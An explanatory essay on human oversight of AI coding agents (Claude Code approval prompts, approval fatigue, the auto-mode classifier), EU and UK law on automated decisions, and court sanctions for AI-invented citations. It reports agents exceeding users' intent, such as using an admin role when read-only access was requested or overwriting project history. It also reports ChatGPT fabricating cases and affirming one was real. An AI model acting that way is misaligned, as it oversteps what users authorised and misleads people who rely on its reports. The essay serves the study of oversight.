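A developer types a request, such as fixing a failing test. The agent's language model proposes an action, for example opening a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. This repeats until the model finishes or asks a question, or the developer interrupts, so a run started by one request can involve many model queries and commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that half of these runs in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, but that by early January 2026 the longest one in a thousand took more than 45 minutes.

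A command can delete files or send a password to an outside server as soon as it runs. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that such effects may never appear in the code the agent produces. A developer who checks only the finished code can therefore miss them.

When Anthropic introduced its classifier in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code asked for permission by default before every file edit and shell command. Developers could also ask for a plan and approve that first, or turn off all prompts with an option named "dangerously-skip-permissions". Auto mode handed most approvals to the classifier, a second model that screens commands before they run.

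| Mode | Initiates | Authorizes | Reviews before effect | If the developer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each command | Developer | Developer, command by command | Developer, if she reads the prompt | The agent waits |
| Approve a plan | Developer | Developer, once, for the plan | Developer, for the plan only | The agent waits, then works under whichever command setting she has chosen |
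| Let everything run | Developer | Developer, in advance, for whatever the agent does | Nobody | The agent continues |
| Classifier | Developer | Developer, through her request and settings, as the classifier interprets them | Classifier, for commands that don't skip it | The agent continues unless the classifier blocks it |

The table leaves out accountability because the mode doesn't determine who is accountable. Wu and colleagues treat developers as responsible for both the agent's code and its actions, and an employer may well be accountable for both too. In Baum and Laux's terms, a developer who approves each command is in the loop for every command, even if she never reads any of them.

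### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic took this as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex, a problem known as approval fatigue. It also acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

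That acknowledgement weakens the inference considerably. If one command in a hundred deserves refusal, a developer who reads every prompt and judges it correctly will approve 99%, which is more than real users do. A careful reader can also have the same approval rate as someone who refuses at random. Suppose that 30 commands in 1,000 are dangerous. A developer who refuses exactly those 30 and one who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%, but the second catches only about one dangerous command on average.

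Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. But a plan is also more likely than a single command to contain something users don't want, and they may reject it only because they prefer another approach. The gap between 39% and 3% is therefore weak evidence, at best, that users refuse more often when a request is easier to judge.

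Users' settings are better evidence that many people would rather not be asked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The approval rate excludes commands that run without a prompt.

### The planted commands

Testing whether people read permission prompts requires showing them one they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research vendor and described them as professional testers. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study, so their own projects were not at risk. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

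Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic describes these commands as "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them or define the term. Elsewhere in the post, it says the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

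The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The other entries in this table follow from how often the two disagreed, which Anthropic also reports.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both screened every command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, so they would have added little as a second check.

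The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when in the session each tester saw the command. If the testers who got through 50 or more prompts also clicked fastest, fatigue would explain only part of the fall.

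The test is still direct evidence that most of these people approved a command they should have refused, which the approval rate could not have shown. How far the result applies to developers at work is less certain. Testers with nothing to lose may read less carefully than developers whose own databases are at risk, although knowing they are being evaluated probably makes testers more careful.

Anthropic was also measuring its own product. It has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since it reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). The classifier's 89% means little without a false alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. The best available figure comes from March, when an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff.

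### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The catch rate was much higher in an independent experiment with people who don't work in software. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. In another group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest, including all seven, to the participant. That group blocked 53.9%.

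Several differences from Anthropic's test could explain the gap. Yan's experiment used only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third deserved refusal. It is harder for a developer to judge her sixtieth line of code, especially if the previous 59 were harmless. Yan's actions were also milder than Anthropic's, and participants may have refused some because they didn't want them. Still, the experiment suggests that the 13.6% figure depends on the kind of prompt as well as the people reading it.

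Surveys of developers fit Anthropic's account better. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

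Of these people, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is accurate, a user's overall approval rate is a poor guide to how she treats the dangerous requests. But people may overestimate their own care, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that should have stood out.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so careful code review evidently doesn't make people review actions carefully. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% versus 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. Knowing about the risk doesn't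 seem to be enough to make developers review actions closely, though a survey can't establish why.

People who read an agent's output can still miss its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects without visible signs of failure. They often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

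### Approving less and interrupting more

A developer can also let the agent run and watch it. The February 2026 study of autonomy covered the months before auto mode, when Claude Code asked about each action by default. It found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next stop.)

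These trends are compatible because one kind of supervision replaces the other. Someone who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she switches off the prompts, interrupting is the only way to stop a run. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight, but acknowledges that these users may simply attempt harder tasks that need more human input.

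An interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval. The agent can't proceed without an approval, so someone who just wants it to proceed has a reason to click without reading. Someone who interrupts chooses to stop work that would otherwise continue, usually because she has noticed something, though not necessarily a danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

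The rise in interruptions also doesn't show that people watch the sessions in which they have switched off the prompts. Both trends are averages across users, so in principle nobody might watch those sessions, and all the interruptions could come from sessions with the prompts on. If so, and if turns were spread evenly, the interruption rate in sessions with the prompts on would have risen from about 6% (5% ÷ 0.8) to 15% (9% ÷ 0.6). This is unlikely, but the averages can't rule out a less extreme version.

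An attentive developer can interrupt a long run that is going in the wrong direction, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before she has read it.

### Does overseeing wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that overseeing an agent damages the abilities that oversight requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when it fails. A developer who spends months approving an agent's commands may lose the knowledge she needs to recognize a bad one.

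They also describe a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. Users would then scrutinize the work even less, making their approval even weaker evidence of its quality.

The drop in the testers' catch rate supports this argument's claim about fatigue within a session. The claim about lasting loss of skill depends on other research, including studies of essay writing and of automation in general, and seems less certain for coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine's user only evaluates results, whereas an agent's user has to authorize actions while following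 a plan as it unfolds.

Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include grouping related actions for review, scheduling breaks, rotating staff, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They would rest or retrain a reviewer who missed a planted error, and they want automatic checks to supplement human review where no judgement is necessary. Anthropic also planted errors in its test, but used the missed commands as a reason to give the decision to a classifier.

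The case for doing so is fairly strong when the alternative is a developer who no longer reads the prompts. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous. At the rates from the planted test, a person would catch one or two of the dangerous commands and the classifier about nine. At the March false alarm rate, the classifier would also block around 40 harmless commands, but the agent can usually recover from a mistaken block by trying another way. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the classifier stopped the agent when it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

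Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the planted test because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the work, and a model graded the harm.

The classifier did worse on real misbehaviour than on the planted commands. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

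The March post therefore said that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action. The August post reported results for average users and made auto mode the default. The two positions are consistent, but the default also applies to the minority who check every action, unless they change it.

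### Who reviews when the classifier is the default

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. A developer who keeps the default now starts the work and leaves approvals to the classifier.

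In the March design, the classifier didn't screen file reads and edits inside the project folder. When it blocks a command, it returns the reason to the agent, which looks for another way or asks the user. Claude Code goes back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The developer may therefore see very few of the decisions the classifier makes for her, including its mistakes.

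People still review the finished code. The self-driving company Nuro, one of Anthropic's examples, runs agents overnight and has their pull requests ready for review by morning. A reviewer can reject the code before it enters the product, but the commands that produced it took effect hours earlier. To check those commands, the reviewer would have to read a log, and in a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

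Other people influence the decisions without seeing the individual commands. Anthropic's staff write the default rules on what to block, and a company's administrators can add their own, but neither group can notice that a particular command is wrong for a particular project. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. To follow that advice, the developer must recognize beforehand that a session will include such a change.

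Whoever reviews a command may need to see more than the command itself. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever is in setup.py. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the prompt had told the user too little and 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval.

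A classifier that reads only the command's text has the same difficulty. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and passes the resulting changes to a second model. If that model rejects them, the system restores the earlier state. In tests where harmless-looking commands started harmful code, harm still occurred in 7.8% of tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. The system can't undo anything already sent from the computer, so it cuts off the network while the command runs.

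## European law on human involvement in automated decisions

A developer who approves a command without reading it has still authorized the agent to run it. European data protection law gives this kind of approval far less weight when a computer's decision is about a person.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

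Under joint guidance from the EU's data protection regulators, an organization can't avoid the article's rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee sign each one. An employee who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement. The person involved must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

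The regulators' test requires both authority and competence. A clerk who has permission to change a refusal but doesn't understand how the office calculates rent reductions would not meet it. Neither would the adviser at the tenants' charity, who understands the calculation but can't change anything.

The lawyer Thomas Helbing writes in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that programming the software or helping to train it does not take a decision outside the article. A decision falls outside it when a person has the power to review the result on its merits and modify it, and actually uses that power. Starting the system does even less to exempt a decision, because someone who only presses a button to begin a run has not reviewed the result.

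### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Cases are harder when one company's computer produces a number and another company makes the formal decision. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scores how likely a person is to repay a loan by assigning them to a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as that group did.

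A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

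OQ started the process by applying for a loan. SCHUFA's software produced the score, and the lender formally refused the loan. If Article 22 applied only to the refusal, SCHUFA had merely prepared the lender's decision.

The Court rejected that reading and held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. The German court had found that lenders draw strongly on the score and that an insufficient score almost always leads to a refusal. Where a score plays such a determining role, producing it is a decision under Article 22, regardless of who signs the refusal.

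The Court was also worried about a gap in accountability, in which no company would be both able and obliged to explain OQ's score to her. A lender generally can't explain a score, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The agency can, but it would have no duty to do so if the lender alone had made the decision.

How strongly a lender must rely on a score is less clear, since the Court set no threshold. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the Court took its description of lenders' behaviour from the referring court. Like the approval rates for coding agents, a high refusal rate doesn't show whether anyone considered each case, since a bank employee who studies every application will also refuse nearly everyone with a low score if low scores are usually right. This matters for an applicant like OQ, because only an employee who looked into her case could notice that some of the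 data was wrong.

In a simpler Austrian case, a consumer applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed her application and then rejected it within about a minute. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the Austrian regulator reconstructed the process and found no human involvement in the rejection. In September 2025 it applied Article 22 to the supplier and to KSV1870, the agency whose score had been decisive. It barred KSV1870 from scoring the complainant for automated decisions without her consent. A person had started this process too, but she was the customer, and applying did nothing to protect her from an automated rejection.

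PwC Legal groups SCHUFA with a second Court of Justice ruling, Case C-203/22 from 2025, in which a mobile phone company turned a customer away because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Companies can face large fines. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

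### Article 14 and its stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or determine who receives essential public benefits. The developer must enable the people assigned to oversight to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, but the clerk who starts the run of 400 unread letters can fully do only one of them.

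| What Article 14 says an overseer must be able to do | Whether the clerk can |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | No: she has no training and sees no output |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | No: nobody has warned her, though the danger would begin only once she read the letters |
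| Interpret the output correctly | No |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | In part: she can decline to start a run, but can't correct or withdraw a single letter |
| Intervene or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state | Yes, if the cancel command works and halting midway does no harm |

The stop button comes last in the list, and an overseer would need the first three abilities to know when to use it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, those three concern epistemic access, and the other two are forms of causal power. Reversing an output differs from stopping the system because it can help a tenant whose letter has already arrived.

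The condition that the system stop in a safe state also matters. When Knight Capital's router stopped, the firm was left with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions. If the clerk halts a run after 200 letters about a change in how to pay rent, half the tenants will pay the old way and half the new way.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require anyone to read each output. It lists what overseers must be able to do, and a separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This suggests that legislators deliberately chose not to require review of every output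 in other cases.

None of this is binding yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed them. It entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

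Article 22 of the GDPR appears to be unchanged so far. In October 2026 Rijo still described its restriction on solely automated decisions as current law. A proposal the European Commission published in November 2025 would rewrite the article as a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed, and would make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, lists a joint opinion on the proposal in *Automated decision making, profiling and Online tracking*.

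### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 counts a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on February 5, 2026 and do not apply retroactively. The same definition applies to the police and other law enforcement bodies under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the UK's Data Protection Act.

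The new wording mostly confirms what the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had already been telling organizations. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the critical question is whether a person can really influence a decision before it is applied and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". This is close to the EU regulators' test, but it explicitly requires that the person be able to act before the decision takes effect. A reader who catches a mistake after the letter has gone out may help the tenant, but she took no part in the original decision.

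The consequence of having no such person has changed much more. Under the EU's rule, the decision is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The UK now allows most automated decisions with safeguards. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, describes this change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The organization must tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Narrower conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

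A British organization now has less reason to pretend that somebody reviewed a decision, because it can often admit that nobody did and offer the safeguards. This could make its claims about oversight more honest. But the affected person now has more responsibility for challenging mistakes, and she may not know that anything is wrong.

On March 31, the ICO published a draft of *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) for consultation. The ICO's accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which covers the draft's likely effects, mentions evidence that organizations put meaningful human involvement into practice inconsistently. The ICO also plans a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

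The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asked for evidence about AI agents on October 8, 2026. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organizations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set approval thresholds in proportion to the risk. It mentions human approval of high-risk actions as one emerging approach, and accepts that extra prompts and approval steps may cause friction. Given how Anthropic's testers treated dangerous commands, organizations that use an approval step will probably need some evidence that people refuse the actions they should.

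### Whether a duty of oversight helps

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22. Under the wording of Article 22, it can be enough that a person took part in the decision process, even if she approved everything. Article 14 calls for someone the organization has prepared to monitor the system and who can intervene effectively. Such an overseer may prevent more harm by intervening in a few decisions than a clerk does by routinely approving all of them.

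That seems right about the wording, but the regulators' guidance narrows the gap, because regulators already refuse to count the clerk's clicks as human involvement. Article 22 also applies to each decision, an advantage that Baum and Laux's comparison leaves out. Suppose an alert picks out 40 of the day's 400 letters, and a trained officer catches three of the four wrong ones. By most standards this is effective oversight, but a machine alone still settled the fourth tenant's case, and Article 22 gives her grounds to challenge that.

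A more basic objection is that people often can't do what such laws expect of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight the policies call for. He argued that the policies therefore do harm by legitimizing flawed or controversial systems. An agency can point to the official who checks the results instead of showing that the system is good enough to use. The official is also easy to blame when something goes wrong. Baum and Laux themselves cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which giving people algorithmic risk assessments sometimes made their decisions worse or less fair.

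Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted the system.

One reply to Green is that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so an organization whose overseers catch nothing has not complied. This works only if someone measures what overseers catch, and Baum and Laux admit there is no agreed standard of "safe enough" to measure against. They suggest dividing oversight into layers, with someone independent of the front-line reviewer looking at patterns across many decisions and someone else checking compliance with the rules. That would bring the law closer to the institutional scrutiny Green wants, though the scrutiny would still begin after the agency has chosen the system.

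Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that oversight is only one of its requirements. Developers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check the quality of their data and reach a suitable level of accuracy, regardless of who oversees the system. And if legislators dropped the duty of oversight, many agencies would presumably run the same systems with nobody able to correct them.

These replies work better for Article 14 than for Article 22, where Green's objection is strong. Under Article 22, adding a reviewer can make a prohibited system lawful. As Helbing explains, once a person has genuinely reviewed the result, the decision falls outside the prohibition and the right to obtain human intervention no longer applies. An organization therefore gains a good deal by appearing to have a competent reviewer. If the reviewer only skims, the person affected has lost a protection, received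 very little in return, and will have trouble finding out that the review was inadequate.

### The letters under these tests

Most of the housing office's letters raise no issue under Article 22 or its British replacement. A notice about bin collection has no legal or similarly significant effect, and a letter that copies a correct balance from the rent account involves no decision. But if the model decides who qualifies for a rent reduction and writes to each tenant with the answer, a refusal probably has a significant enough effect, because it can cost a family hundreds of pounds a year.

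| Arrangement | Is there meaningful human involvement in the decision? |
|---|---|
| The clerk starts the run and the letters go out unread | No: she influences no tenant's result |
| The clerk releases each letter without reading it | No: her approval is a token step |
| The clerk checks each answer against the tenant's file before releasing it | Yes, if she understands the rules and may change the answer |
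| A trained officer checks the letters that an alert picks out before they go | Yes for the letters she checks; probably not for the rest |
| An auditor reads fifty letters every Friday after they have gone | No for those letters, though she may improve later ones |

The cancel command doesn't change the first answer. The clerk can use it to stop every tenant from getting a decision that morning, but she can't use it to change one family's refusal to an acceptance. The head of housing's approval of the whole scheme last spring has the same defect, because he didn't consider any tenant's case when he gave it.

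The office might try to avoid the problem by having the model recommend an answer and an officer make the decision. That works if she weighs other information and sometimes reaches a different result. If she refuses almost everyone the model marks as ineligible, the SCHUFA judgment suggests that an EU court could treat the model's mark as the decision.

In an EU country, the office would need one of the three exceptions to keep sending decisions its staff had not read. In Britain it could usually continue, unless the model used sensitive data such as a tenant's disability, but it would have to tell tenants about the automated decision and how to contest it. The notice would make complaints a better way to detect errors, since it gives a tenant a reason to question a refusal she might otherwise have accepted.

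When a tenant challenges an automated decision, EU regulators expect a person with the authority to change it to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything the tenant has added. The landlord must arrange this review and would face any fine. The clerk who started the system would normally not be liable to the regulator, whereas a lawyer can face professional sanctions for signing a document without checking it.

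## Court filings with invented citations

A lawyer who files a document in court signs it and answers to the judge for its contents. If a language model wrote the document and nobody read it before she filed it, she is still clearly accountable. Court filings are therefore a good place to test whether accountability can make up for missing review.

Since 2023, lawyers in many countries have filed documents citing court decisions that do not exist. A language model can easily produce such citations because it generates plausible text, and legal citations follow a fixed format.

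### Mata v. Avianca

A passenger, Roberto Mata, sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit, but his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. Judge Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, describes how Schwartz moved from general questions to prompts such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made the cases up.

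Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Castel couldn't find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz collected excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, and LoDuca signed that submission too. At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it answered that it was. Schwartz and LoDuca didn't admit what had happened until late May, ten weeks after Avianca's warning, and they never withdrew the original filing.

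Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to their client and to every judge named on an invented decision. He noted that the case would have looked quite different if they had told the truth soon after Avianca's warning.

### What a signature certifies

LoDuca's signature had legal consequences under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who presents a document to a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. She certifies this to the best of her knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so courts don't punish her merely for being wrong about the law. The duty continues after filing, and she breaks the rule if she keeps relying on a document after learning that it has no merit.

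A lawyer who signs a filing authorizes it and becomes accountable for it. She also vouches that she has looked into its arguments, but she can sign without having done so. LoDuca had made no inquiry, and Castel treated this as bad faith. Castel had to find bad faith to impose sanctions because he had raised the question himself. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer gets 21 days to withdraw the document. If she doesn't, the court can sanction her for unreasonable conduct without finding bad faith.

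English lawyers have similar duties under their professional rules. Barristers, who argue cases, must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court or draft arguments they don't consider properly arguable. Solicitors, who deal with clients and run the case, must not mislead the court either, and remain accountable for work that others do for them. Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) applied these duties to AI in her High Court judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. She said lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even if somebody else ran the query, and compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for what a trainee writes.

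Courts don't accept "the tool wrote it" as an answer, because a lawyer is responsible for what she presents to the court, wherever the text came from. She would have to check a trainee's work too. Checking whether an English case exists is also easy, since the National Archives publishes judgments online. A lawyer who blames the tool for an invented case is in effect admitting that she didn't check it.

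In a New York case called LiveVideo, a lawyer did even less than LoDuca. He let other people use his court login to file documents he "did not write, review, or authorize", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026). The court still held him to his Rule 11 duties, because a lawyer can't delegate them.

### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

Ayinde, a homeless man, sued the London Borough of Haringey for temporary accommodation. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, wrote and signed his grounds, which cited five cases that didn't exist. The charity that had hired her, Haringey Law Centre, did not normally check barristers' citations. The council's solicitor reported that he couldn't find the cases. Forey then drafted a reply dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre sent it after changing only "I" and "me" to "we". A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to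 pay the council £2,000 each and referred the matter to their regulators.

Nobody has established where the five cases came from. Forey denied using AI tools for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries of search results without realizing it. Sharp thought Forey had either included false cases deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it. Either would be contempt of court. The court decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because Forey was very junior and there were questions about her supervision. The courts could hold her to account without knowing who or what had invented the cases.

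Sharp's judgment also covered Al-Haroun, an £89.4 million claim against a bank. The client had used AI tools himself, and his solicitor copied the research into a witness statement without checking it. A barrister who saw the papers advised against the application but, according to the solicitor's lawyer, didn't point out the false citations. The judge's assistant went through 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases didn't exist. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The High Court accepted that the solicitor hadn't known the citations were false, but still referred him to his regulator.

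### Heavier penalties in 2026

In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a New York trademark case, the defendant's lawyer cited 60 cases in a brief, 14 of which didn't exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that even on his own account he had broken Rule 11 by submitting cases without reading them.

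According to Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation*, the lawyer blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms" in a response that also contained a false citation. He then filed another document citing a nonexistent case. In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a ruling on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. According to Eslinger's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (2026), the money goes to the lawyers who uncovered his use of AI.

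A Louisiana lawyer's clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a filing, so the lawyer asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

| Case | Who used the AI tool | Who filed or signed | Who read it beforehand | Who found the errors | What followed |
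|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mata (2023) | Schwartz | LoDuca | LoDuca, for style only | Avianca's lawyers, then the judge | $5,000 fine; letters to the client and judges |
| Ayinde (2025) | Not established | Forey | Nobody checked the citations | The council's solicitor | £2,000 each from Forey and the law centre; referrals to regulators |
| Al-Haroun (2025) | The client | The client and his solicitor | A barrister saw the papers; nobody checked the citations | The judge's assistant | Solicitor referred to his regulator |
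| Flycatcher (2026) | The defendant's lawyer | The same lawyer | AI tools, three times | Opposing counsel | Default judgment against the client; $38,877.59 from the lawyer |
| Louisiana case (2026) | The lawyer | The same lawyer | A clerk, first draft only | The judge | $1,000 fine and a course |

Several people can be accountable for a brief without any of them reading its citations. In an Illinois case from December 2025, a partner used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer reviewed it but didn't think his job included checking the cases. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. Another court had already sanctioned the same partner for at least 12 invalid citations.

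### What the number of cases can show

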